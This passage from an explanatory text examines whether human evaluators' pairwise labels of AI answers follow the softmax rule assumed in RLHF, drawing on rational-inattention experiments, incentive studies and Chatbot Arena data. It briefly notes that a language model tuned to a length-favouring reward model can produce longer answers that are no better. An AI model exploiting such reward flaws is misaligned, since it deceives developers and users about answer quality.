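where b is the price in both directions. Small rewards raise the log odds almost in proportion, as under the Shannon cost. When rewards are large, the exponential term dominates and the error rate falls only in inverse proportion to the reward. The choice curve is therefore S-shaped, but it flattens much sooner than a logistic.

A third alternative raises mutual information to a power, so that the cost is κI^σ. If σ is greater than 1, each further nat costs more than the last. Within any one decision problem, choices still follow the logit formula, as if each nat had a constant cost of κσI^(σ−1). But when the stakes go up, the person learns more, which raises the cost per nat and lowers β. One value of β therefore cannot be assumed to carry over from one problem to another.

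### Red and blue balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested these ideas on students at New York University and Columbia. Each screen showed 100 balls, each red or blue, and the students knew beforehand how likely each number of red balls was. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. Students who finished early had to wait for everyone else, so they gained little by hurrying.

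In two of the four experiments, students earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize. Expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning, however a student values money, so the points fix the utility scale independently of the choices.

The first experiment tested Matějka and McKay's idea that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. At first, 28 students chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a risky one that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49, so they had little reason to look closely. Dean and Neligh then added an option worth 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. When there were 51, the share who picked the original risky option rose from 28% to 56%. No random utility model allows this increase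 if people's information stays fixed.

In the second experiment, 52 students said whether there were 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points toward a $40 prize. Rational inattention with any cost function requires that people use their information sensibly and that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. Dean and Neligh found no significant violation of either requirement for 81% of the students. This test is easy to pass because accuracy can rise by any amount or not at all.

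The Shannon cost demands much more, because the log odds of a correct answer must be proportional to the reward. The students were right 67% of the time for 5 points. That one figure determines λ and so the accuracy at every other reward. The same figure also determines the price under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, and under a cost proportional to the square of mutual information:

| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | Shannon cost | Log-likelihood-ratio cost | Mutual information squared |
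|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 40 | 71% | 99.6% | 95% | 82% |
| 70 | 72% | 99.99% | 97% | 87% |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.999% | 98% | 89% |

At a reward of 95 points, the Shannon cost predicts less than one mistake in half a million choices, but the students made a mistake in one in four. To fit both the lowest and the highest reward, λ would have to rise from about 7 to about 85 points per nat. The log-likelihood-ratio cost fits only slightly better. When Dean and Neligh fitted a power of mutual information to the data, they estimated an exponent of σ = 4.23, so doubling the information multiplies its cost by about 19.

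These calculations exaggerate the Shannon cost's failure because they treat the students as one person. Some students were right about half the time at every reward and others almost always, and pooling them flattens the curve of accuracy against reward. But Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of reward levels for each student separately. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon cost implies in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly faster in only 8. They acknowledge that differences in difficulty between screens could also make accuracy appear to rise too slowly in these comparisons, though they expect such differences to be small with so many balls.

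In the third experiment, 54 students had to tell whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, with $10 at stake, and Dean and Neligh raised the prior probability of 47 from 50% to 85% in steps. The Shannon cost implies that each student stops looking at a fixed level of confidence, so students whose prior already exceeds that level should not look at all. About 30% of the students who should not have looked always gave the likelier answer, compared with 0% to 13% of those who should have. Among the students who should have looked, final confidence did not change significantly in five of six comparisons. This is fair support for the prediction, but every cost built from a fixed function T implies the same behavior, so the result doesn't favor entropy over the other costs of this kind.

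The last experiment tested invariance under compression. Twenty-three students earned $10 for saying correctly whether more than 50 balls were red. The number of red balls ranged from 41 to 60, or over a narrower range in other rounds. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from an even split, whereas the Shannon cost implies no change. A neighborhood cost best described 73% of the students, in some cases with a further adjustment for how they responded to rewards, and the plain Shannon cost best described 17%.

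This failure is a bigger problem for the logit formula than the slow response to rewards. A rising price of information can explain the slow response, and the formula can still hold within each decision problem. Here, people chose differently in different states even though the payoffs and the prior were the same. No value of β can account for that, because β only scales payoff differences.

### Is nearness the problem?

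Dean and Neligh's second experiment partly answers the objection that balls on a screen are an unfair test of the Shannon cost. On this view, mutual information was never meant to describe eyesight, and it might work well where every pair of states is equally similar. The second experiment has only two states, so there is just one pair to tell apart. The closeness of 49 to 51 may make the task hard, but this would only raise λ, and the log odds should still be proportional to the reward. They were far from proportional. Neighborhood costs don't explain the result either, since with two states they give the same curve as the Shannon cost.

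*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the study that used arithmetic. In it, 55 people saw seven equations and had to say whether three or four were correct. Visual resemblance matters little in this task, because anyone can check each equation. People were right 83% of the time when the reward was 5 points and 84% when it was 95. If the 83% reflects a Shannon cost, mistakes should have almost disappeared at the higher reward. Caplin, Martin and colleagues suspect that people were near their limit, and a defender of the Shannon cost could also say that the remaining mistakes were slips that no amount of attention would have prevented. A model of costly attention would then need a separate account of the slips, and the slips rather than λ would determine how often people are wrong.

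Caplin, Martin and colleagues tested Sims's original assumption of a fixed capacity, which implies that accuracy in tasks like these shouldn't depend on the reward. They reanalyzed data from several experiments and rejected the assumption for judging the colors of balls, counting dots and recognizing shapes. They couldn't reject it for the equations or for judging the size of an angle, where looking harder may not help much.

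In the shapes experiment, online workers saw 24 polygons and said whether seven-sided or nine-sided ones were more common. Their accuracy was 63% when a correct answer added 1 percentage point to their chance of winning $10, and 69% when it added 16. Fixed capacity implies that accuracy should have stayed at 63%, while the Shannon cost implies that it should have risen to 99.98%. The observed 69% fits neither, but is much closer to fixed capacity. These figures again pool different people and levels of difficulty, so they understate how much any one person's accuracy responds to the incentive.

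The best evidence for the defender comes from fitting individuals separately. Dewan and Neligh (2020), in *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention*, asked people to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, and varied the reward in fine steps so that they could trace each person's accuracy as a function of the reward. Over 85% of the participants behaved as if they had some information cost, though only a little more than half became more accurate as the reward rose. Among those who did, four kinds of cost gave the best fits:

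| Information cost | Accuracy as the reward rises | Share of responsive people it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | logistic curve | about two-thirds, together with Tsallis entropy |
| Tsallis entropy | S-shaped, reversed S-shaped or steadily flattening | about two-thirds, together with mutual information |
| Fixed cost of looking | one sudden jump | about a quarter |
| Cost of making a normally distributed signal more precise | steadily flattening | about one in seven |

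So a logistic curve describes some people's response to rewards, or comes close. But not all of the two-thirds is evidence for the Shannon cost, since Tsallis entropy has an extra parameter and can produce quite different curves. The people with a fixed cost show how pooled data can mislead. Each of them guesses when the reward is low and counts when it is high. If their thresholds differ, the group's average accuracy rises smoothly with the reward and may look logistic, even though none of them follows a logistic curve.

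The Shannon cost has predicted behavior well in experiments on transactions, which are further from perception. Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart studied people deciding whether to take part in a transaction whose consequences they could learn about beforehand. As the Shannon cost predicts, people with higher costs of acquiring and processing information responded more strongly to payments for taking part, and agreed based on worse information. But Dean and Neligh point out that the same two predictions follow from a much broader class of information costs, most of which don't lead to the logit formula.

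## Whether the premises hold for human evaluators

Someone who compares two AI answers is in much the same position as the chooser in rational inattention. They don't know at first which answer is better, and finding out takes effort. Laboratory results cast doubt on the Shannon cost, but even if it held exactly, the labels would follow a softmax rule in the reward that a developer wants to learn only under five further premises:

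- The evaluator's own payoff from a label rises in step with the reward.
- The two answers look equally promising before the evaluator studies them.
- Information costs the same for every pair.
- An evaluator who studied both answers fully would judge them by the developer's standard.
- Evaluators whose labels the developer pools have the same utilities and the same β.

### What an evaluator gains from a label

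If a developer pays a flat fee per label, the evaluator earns the same whichever answer they pick, so money adds nothing to the utility difference between the answers. That difference then comes only from the evaluator's wish to do the job well. Someone without that wish would learn nothing about the answers and click on whichever is nearer.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a conflict of interest. The evaluator's utility is the value of the pay minus the effort of working carefully, and the developer can't observe the effort. The evaluator therefore chooses what share of the pairs to judge carefully and labels the rest by coin flip.

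Guessing of this kind changes the shape of the choice curve. Suppose an evaluator guesses on 20% of the pairs and follows a logistic curve with β = 1 on the others. They pick the better answer 68% of the time when the reward difference is 1 and 80% of the time when it is 2. The log odds are 0.78 and 1.42, so doubling the difference doesn't double them. The evaluator never picks the better answer more than 90% of the time, however large the difference.

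In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) also consider a version in which effort is the inverse temperature. Halving effort then halves the log odds for every pair, and choices still follow a softmax rule. So low effort does much less harm if it makes people slightly careless on every pair than if it makes them skip some pairs altogether.

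A bonus for correct labels motivates evaluators, but it doesn't make their payoff rise in proportion to the reward. If a correct label earns $1, the payoff difference is $1 whether one answer is slightly better or vastly better. Someone with utility equal to money and an information cost of λ = 0.5 would pick the better answer 88% of the time in every pair, so the labels would show which answer is better but not by how much. For three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the log odds of picking the better answer would be 2 in each pair, but a softmax rule would require the log odds of the best over the worst to be 4, the sum of the other two.

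Paying evaluators to agree with an expert causes a milder form of the same problem. If the expert follows a logistic curve with β = 1, the evaluator's log odds are 0.92, 1.52 and 1.93 at reward differences of 1, 2 and 4. The log odds level off because at a difference of 4 the expert is already almost certain to pick the better answer.

Bonuses may not change behavior much. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Some could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences an AI fact-checker was least sure about, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, which people also found harder, accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without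 it, but this difference was only just statistically significant.

For most comparisons, the developer doesn't know the correct label and so can't pay evaluators for choosing it. One solution is to mix in "golden questions", whose answers the developer knows. Liu and colleagues recommend using pairs that resemble the rest and on which an existing reward model is very confident. In their test with 90 people, those who got every golden question right were also more accurate on the other comparisons. The gap was larger than when people were separated by obvious checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Golden questions can therefore help identify careful evaluators, but the pairs on which a reward model is most confident tend to be easy, so a bonus tied to them gives evaluators little reason to search for subtle errors.

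A developer can also show some pairs twice and check whether the labels match. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of four data sets, a developer would have to compare 100 to 500 labels with an expert's to detect guessing, because so many of the pairs are close. Checking repeated pairs often takes fewer labels. However, an evaluator who always picks the longer answer would pass this consistency check.

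Incentives weaken further when evaluators see an AI's suggestion before they decide. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies an evaluator who can either accept the suggestion or work to check it. Suppose that catching a share e of the AI's mistakes costs the evaluator e²/2. If a correct label earns R and the AI is wrong with probability p, the evaluator's best choice is e = Rp. To get half of the mistakes caught, the developer must pay 5 per correct label when the AI errs 10% of the time, and 50 when it errs 1% of the time. The paper proves that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of maintaining effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

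Their remedy is to plant wrong suggestions in a small share of the tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. In the same example, planting them in 5% of tasks and paying a bonus of 10 makes the evaluator catch half of the mistakes, however good the AI is. This requires tasks with known answers, and evaluators must not be able to tell which mistakes were planted.

### What an evaluator sees at a glance

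An evaluator can usually tell two AI answers apart before reading them, by their order, length and headings. If they believe that longer answers tend to be better, the longer one starts with a higher default probability. If that prior is strong enough, a rationally inattentive evaluator picks the favored answer more often than not even when it is worse, as in the earlier example, where they did so 53% of the time.

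Evaluators can reasonably use length as a clue to quality if longer answers are better on average. But a reward model fitted to their labels may reward length regardless of quality, and a language model tuned to maximize that reward can produce longer answers that are no better.

Order is easier to correct for than length, because the developer can change the order without changing the answers. Suppose that being on the left adds 1 to an answer's log odds and that β = 1. An evaluator then picks an answer that is better by 1 with probability 88% when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. If the developer randomizes the order and pools the labels, the probability is 69% for an answer that is better by 1 and 84% for an answer that is better by 2. The corresponding log odds are 0.80 and 1.67. Both are too low, and the second is slightly more than twice the first. Averaging the log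 odds for the two orders, instead of pooling the labels, gives exactly 1 and 2.

### Subtle errors and obvious ones

An evaluator may need only seconds to reject an answer that ignores the question, but ten minutes to find a false citation in a fluent one. The cost of a nat of information therefore varies from pair to pair, and so does β.

Difficulty can affect how accurately people check facts. In the first round of Jain and colleagues' study, the majority verdict of unassisted raters was correct for 81% of all 1,918 sentences, but for 71% of the 280 where the AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest. Pay didn't depend on the sentence, so accuracy was probably lower because these sentences were harder to check, not because the stakes were lower.

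### Whose standard the evaluator applies

If information were free, evaluators would make no mistakes by their own standards, but those standards may differ from the developer's. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could label with perfect consistency, so asking them the same questions again wouldn't reveal the misunderstanding.

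Sometimes an evaluator has no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot answers. One person rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. In 20% of 683 cases where someone had rated two nearly identical items, the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one participant gave 100 points to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. When someone rated two equivalent prompts, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

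These are scores, not comparisons, and someone can use a 100-point scale erratically without changing their mind about which of two answers is better. The softmax rule also allows for random inconsistency.

Inconsistency that favors one side is a bigger problem. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms participants rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent participants changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Part of this pattern may be an artifact, because someone who gives every prompt 100 points is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent participants would produce better reward models.

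Cognitive biases can also keep evaluators from applying the intended standard. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives the example of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. The paper's method lowers β for labels that a language model rates as likely to reflect a bias.

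But no positive β makes the worse answer more popular, so when most evaluators share a bias, the correction has to come from another source. Suppose three quarters of them pick the biased answer, and the language model's verdicts set β to 0.1 for their labels and 0.9 for the others. The fitted score is then about 1.7 higher for the unbiased answer. This may well be the right result, but it comes from the language model's judgment rather than the evaluators'.

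### Pooling different people

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other 76% of the time, while Anthropic's researchers observed 63% agreement among theirs. If all evaluators had the same utilities and β, and every pair were equally difficult, these rates would imply that each person picks the better answer 86% of the time at OpenAI and 75% at Anthropic. But 76% agreement could also come from evaluators who never make mistakes, if 86% of them have one taste and 14% have the opposite taste.

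Even if evaluators have the same utilities, their pooled choices generally don't follow a softmax rule when their values of β differ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes giving each evaluator their own β as a common remedy. This works if the developer records who produced each label and if each person is equally attentive to every pair. It doesn't help when evaluators have different utilities.

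An evaluator can also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who choose by a softmax rule from their current estimates of the rewards, like a viewer still discovering which films they enjoy. It proves that an observer can learn the rewards, up to a constant, if the person's estimates improve fast enough. Practice seems to have helped Jain and colleagues' raters, whose unassisted accuracy was 75% in the first round and 83% in a later one, so pooling labels from both rounds would mix two levels of precision.

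### Defaults and attention in one formula

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, combines the effects of first impressions and unequal difficulty. For answers i and j,

log odds(i over j) = η(i, j) + β(i, j) × (R(i) − R(j)).

R, the reward the developer wants to learn, is the value a person would assign after taking in everything relevant. The default term η covers anything that favors one answer regardless of reward, such as its position or format. The attention β(i, j) is zero or positive and can differ between pairs. If η is zero and β is the same for every pair, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

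Xing states that rational inattention motivates this formula but doesn't fully imply it. Matějka and McKay's formula has the same form, with 1/λ as the attention, but it holds for one fixed set of true payoffs and generally not for averages over different sets. If the evaluator already knew that one answer was better, they would always pick it, and the log odds would be infinite. Xing also lets the default take any value, rather than one determined by the prior and λ, to allow for the effects of order and format.

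Under the formula, evaluators might split almost evenly because the two answers have nearly the same reward, or because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a dangerous mistake that few people notice. Suppose a close pair has a reward difference of 0.2 and attention β = 1, while a hidden pair has a difference of 4 and β = 0.05. The log odds are 0.2 in both cases, so evaluators pick the better answer 55% of the time. A developer who assumes β = 1 for both pairs will underestimate the hidden difference by a factor of 20.

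Collecting more labels is an expensive way to deal with hidden differences. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better, which is 82 for log odds of 0.2 and a 5% risk of error. A single label would be right 98% of the time if evaluators gave the hidden pair an attention of 1, but no number of labels would be enough if they gave it no attention.

### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

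Unequal attention can also lead a reward model to rank answers incorrectly. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number:

| Pair | True reward difference | Attention | Log odds for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε |

The better answer wins a majority in every pair. Now suppose the developer collects the same number of labels for each pair and fits a Bradley–Terry model, with scores x for A, y for B and 0 for C. When the log odds are small, the best fit approximately minimizes

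(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε. The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B outranks A, even though A is better and most evaluators prefer it to B.

The reversal occurs because the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins when every pair is compared equally often. If ε = 0.4 and evaluators compare each pair 100 times, A wins about 60 comparisons with B and 60 with C, for a total of 120. B wins about 40 against A and 88 against C, for a total of 128. B therefore ranks above A because its advantage over C is easy to see.

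The ranking also depends on how often the developer compares each pair. For small ε, A and B tie if the developer compares them with each other twice as often as either with C, and A comes first if the share of A–B comparisons is higher. With equal numbers of comparisons, A also comes first if ε is greater than about 0.63, so the reversal requires weak preferences as well as unequal attention.

Xing gives a general condition for scores to fit the log odds exactly. Such scores exist if and only if the log odds of each answer over the next sum to zero around every loop of comparisons that starts and ends at the same answer. If the comparisons connect all the answers, the scores are also unique up to a constant. This condition extends the product rule for odds, in logarithmic form, to loops of any length. In the example, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores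 fit exactly.

Labels can satisfy the cycle condition and still give misleading scores. If the developer compares only A with B and B with C, the comparisons form no cycle, so the condition holds automatically. Scores of 6ε for A, 5ε for B and 0 for C can then fit the labels perfectly, but they make the gap between B and C five times the gap between A and B, when the true gaps are equal.

Defaults can also satisfy the condition. Suppose each answer has a surface appeal b(i), the default for a pair is the difference in appeal, and attention is constant. Every loop still adds up to zero, but the fitted score is βR(i) + b(i). With β = 1, a polished answer with reward 0 and appeal 1.5 scores higher than a plain answer with reward 1 and no appeal.

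### What choices alone can't separate

Xing also proves that choices can't separate reward, attention and defaults. Labels reveal only the log odds for each pair. For any rewards and any levels of attention, we can choose defaults that make up the difference:

η(i, j) = log odds(i over j) − β(i, j) × (R(i) − R(j)).

In the three-answer example, we could reverse the true rewards to 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C and set attention to 1 for every pair. Defaults of 1 + ε for A over B, 2 + ε for A over C and 1 + 5ε for B over C would then reproduce the log odds exactly. Fitting a larger reward model to the same kind of labels can't rule out the reversed rewards. A Bayesian prior could make them seem unlikely, but if the prior were wrong, more of these labels wouldn't correct it.

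If evaluators have no defaults, their labels show the order of the answers' rewards but not the distances between them. Most evaluators then pick the better answer in any pair that gets some attention, so the labels show that A is better than B and B is better than C. But rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit the labels as well as 2, 1 and 0 if attention is ε/9 for A and B, ε/10 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C. A developer who needs only a ranking could use the majority choice in each pair, which gives the right order here, but one who wants to maximize average reward also needs the distances.

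The proof lets defaults and attention vary freely from pair to pair, and real evaluators are probably more predictable than that. If attention depended only on an answer's length and subject, for example, a developer might be able to estimate it, but would need evidence beyond the labels to justify that assumption. Xing suggests recording how long evaluators take, because response times may help to distinguish pairs that are close from pairs whose differences are hidden.

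### What a study designer can arrange

Under Xing's formula, the softmax rule holds if the presentation is symmetric, every pair is equally difficult, and the evaluator's payoff increases linearly with the reward. The log odds are then a fixed β times the reward difference, and with enough labels, a Bradley–Terry model recovers the rewards up to their scale and an additive constant. Evaluators can be fairly inattentive as long as they are equally attentive to every pair.

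Symmetric presentation is the easiest condition to meet. A designer can hide which system wrote each answer, standardize the formatting and show each pair in both orders. Length is harder to control, because shortening an answer also changes what the evaluator is judging.

A developer can align evaluators' incentives for some pairs. For example, specialists could study a sample of answers at length and score them, and the developer could pay evaluators in proportion to the score of the answer they pick. Unlike a bonus for correct labels, this makes a large mistake cost more than a small one. If evaluators can't tell which pairs are in the sample, they have a reason to treat all pairs the same way. Showing them the scores afterward would also teach them the intended standard, although the specialists may miss something or disagree.

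A designer can't make evaluators have the same utilities, but recording who gave each label and repeating some pairs helps to separate one person's inconsistency from disagreement between people. Selecting evaluators who agree with each other makes the pool more uniform but may exclude people whose preferences the developer wanted to learn.

Uniform difficulty is the hardest condition to arrange. AI assistance can make checking easier, but not equally for every item. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing raters search results and selected evidence raised their accuracy on difficult sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the assistant also showed its reasoning and verdict, raters did better if the verdict was right and worse if it was wrong. Once raters had gained experience, the evidence no longer helped, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy.

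A designer could make difficulty more uniform by leaving out pairs that are hard to judge. But this would remove many of the pairs in which fluent writing makes a serious mistake hard to notice, and the reward model would then have to estimate how bad such mistakes are from comparisons that don't contain them.

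## What human comparison data show about the softmax form

Researchers can refute the softmax rule with comparison labels without knowing the true rewards, because the Bradley–Terry model requires the odds that A beats C to equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question two unnamed language models and vote for the better answer. The data set had 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped the 31% that ended in ties, kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and took the largest group of models that these pairs connect. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

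A Bradley–Terry model of 32 models has only 31 free scores, so it can match 74 pairwise log odds exactly only if those log odds are consistent with one another. Xing divided the log odds into a part that a set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that no set of scores can. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the variation. Sampling noise alone would produce some cyclic variation, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in those sets and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

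The votes therefore come close to following the Bradley–Terry model, but don't follow it exactly. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per vote, equivalent to misjudging the win probability in every even contest by 3.4 percentage points. More than half of that loss is sampling noise, and a rough correction for it reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, equivalent to an error of about 2 percentage points.

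The result depends on how Xing treats ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both models raised p to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. When ties were left out, the result held with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) and with a minimum of 200 (p = 0.008).

Uneven attention could cause such cycles, but so could pooling votes from different prompts or people. Suppose three models have these rewards in three subjects, and each subject accounts for a third of the prompts:

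| Subject | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Math | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If every evaluator follows a softmax rule with β = 1, A beats B 73% of the time on coding and math but 12% of the time on writing, for an average of 52.7%. By the same arithmetic, B beats C 52.7% of the time, and C beats A equally often. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, even though every vote follows the softmax rule.

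A different link function would also make the log odds inconsistent, but the Arena test has little power to detect the difference between logistic and normal links. If A beats B and B beats C, each 70% of the time, A should beat C 84.5% of the time under the logistic curve and 85.3% under the normal. The pairs in Xing's analysis have about 200 votes each, so the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points.

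Cycles in individual judgments are weaker evidence against softmax than cycles in log odds. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often AI judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when they compare long answers to the same question. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These judges are not people, and even in people such rates would be compatible with softmax. If three answers are worth 2, 1 and 0, someone who follows softmax with β = 1 and compares each pair once will produce a cycle 12.7% of the time. If the three answers are equally good, the figure is 25%.

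### Logistic and normal curves compared

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on a much larger set of Arena votes, covering 1,493,621 battles among 129 models. They used half of the battles to construct two extra predictors and checked whether these improved a Bradley–Terry model of the other half. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, only the difference in scores should help. The two models' separate scores didn't help significantly, but predictors designed to capture cycles did (p = 0.001). Testing two sets of predictors raises the chance of a false positive, but not by enough to explain so low a p-value.

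The cycles were of almost no use for prediction. Tang and colleagues used several rating systems to predict each battle from earlier ones and measured the average log loss, which is 0.693 if every forecast is 50%. Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts logistic scores after every game, had a loss of 0.6607. A version that allows cycles had a loss of 0.6611, and using a separate win rate for every pair gave 0.6619.

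The normal curve did about as well as the logistic. TrueSkill, which uses the normal curve, had a loss of 0.6611, compared with 0.6602 for Glicko, which uses the logistic. Both track how uncertain each score is. In chess, tennis and Go, however, TrueSkill predicted better than both Elo and Glicko. These systems also update their scores differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of the curve.

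Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give a cleaner comparison, although their data come from people judging faces and reading passages instead of AI answers. In one data set, 4,091 online workers made 250,249 comparisons of which of two people in photographs looked older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of which of two passages was harder to read. The true ages and standardized reading levels are known, so we can check how many pairs each fitted model puts in the right order:

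| Model of the workers | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, same β for everyone | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Logistic, separate β for each worker | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| Normal, separate β for each worker | 79.17% | 69.30% |
| Logistic, separate guessing rate for each worker | 79.17% | 70.02% |

Replacing the logistic curve with the normal curve lowered accuracy by 0.03 percentage points on the face data and 0.23 on the passage data. Giving every worker the same β lowered it more, by 0.19 and 1.49 points. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to the face data until spammers made up 44% of the workers, models with a separate β for each worker stayed accurate under either curve, while the plain Bradley–Terry model became much less accurate.

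The last row comes from CrowdBT, a model that mixes a worker's logistic curve with its mirror image. For anyone who does better than chance, this is mathematically the same as guessing on a fixed share of the pairs and following the logistic curve on the rest. CrowdBT did better than the softmax rule with individual β on passages and slightly worse on faces. So some workers may guess on some pairs instead of being slightly careless on all of them, but the differences are too small to tell.

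These accuracy figures are also a weak test of any curve, because they depend only on the order of the fitted scores. A better approach is to learn the curve from the data. The method in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) alternates between fitting the scores for a given curve and fitting the best nondecreasing curve for those scores. It predicted soccer, baseball and tennis results better than fixed curves did, but the tests didn't include evaluators' labels.

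All of these data sets contain only pairs, so none of them can test IIA.

### Differences between people

Measuring β directly requires comparisons with known differences in quality. Xing reanalyzed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the gap between the bars was known and ranged from 0 to 3 steps. A logistic curve fitted to everyone's choices had a slope of 1.14 per step, but individual slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. With a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would therefore pick the closer bar 61% of the time and the most sensitive person 94%.

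Xing also found that when people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, nearly the same increase as for a one-step advantage in angle. This pattern resembles a default that favors one option. But people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it.

A single choice contained 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time contained 0.035 bits about that difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

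Comparing two angles is a perceptual task, very different from comparing two essays. Evaluators of AI answers might differ from one another more than these participants did, because they can disagree about what makes an answer good. They might also differ less, if a developer has selected and trained them. The experiment does show that people can have very different values of β on the same task, even when the right answer isn't a matter of taste.

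### What response times add

Without an assumption about noise, choices don't even show which of two options a person prefers. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls this well known but rarely stated. Suppose that answer x feels better than answer y by 1 in 70% of comparisons and worse by 3 in the other 30%. The evaluator picks x 70% of the time, but x is worse by 0.2 on average. The softmax rule excludes this case only because it assumes that the noise in the difference is symmetric.

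Response times can exclude it without that assumption, as long as people decide faster when the difference feels larger. In the example, the evaluator would choose y quickly and x slowly. Write p for the probability of choosing x, and F(x, t) for the share of x choices that take no longer than t. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x is at least as good as y on average if

p × F(x, t) ≥ (1 − p) × F(y, t)

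for every t. In other words, whatever time limit we set, the person must have chosen x within it at least as often as y. The condition always holds for softmax choosers whose response times behave this way, and for the standard drift diffusion model, so someone who trusts either model loses nothing by using it.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two answers that nobody has compared directly. Suppose evaluators prefer z to x 80% of the time and z to y 60% of the time. A softmax rule with constant β implies that y is better than x, since y loses to z less often. But z might beat x more often only because that pair is less noisy.

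Response times can distinguish these cases. In 20% of the comparisons of z and x, noise pushes the felt difference below zero and the evaluator picks x. By symmetry, noise pushes the difference above twice its average equally often. Those are the fastest choices of z, and they make up a quarter of all choices of z over x, so the response time at the 25th percentile is the time the evaluator takes when the felt difference is exactly twice its average. For z and y, the corresponding percentile is the 67th. If this time is 5 seconds for z and x and 3 seconds for z and y, the average felt difference is smaller for z and x, so x is better than y.

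If every pair has the same noise distribution, researchers can use response times to predict the exact choice probability for the new pair without assuming that the curve is logistic. They could then use these predictions to test whether it is.

Applying this to AI answers will be harder than applying it to bars. Long answers take longer to read, whatever their quality, so a developer would have to separate reading time from deciding time. Hidden flaws are a bigger problem, because an evaluator who doesn't notice a false citation may quickly prefer the answer that contains it. The response time would then correctly indicate a strong preference, but for the worse answer.

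### When the wrong curve still gives the right order

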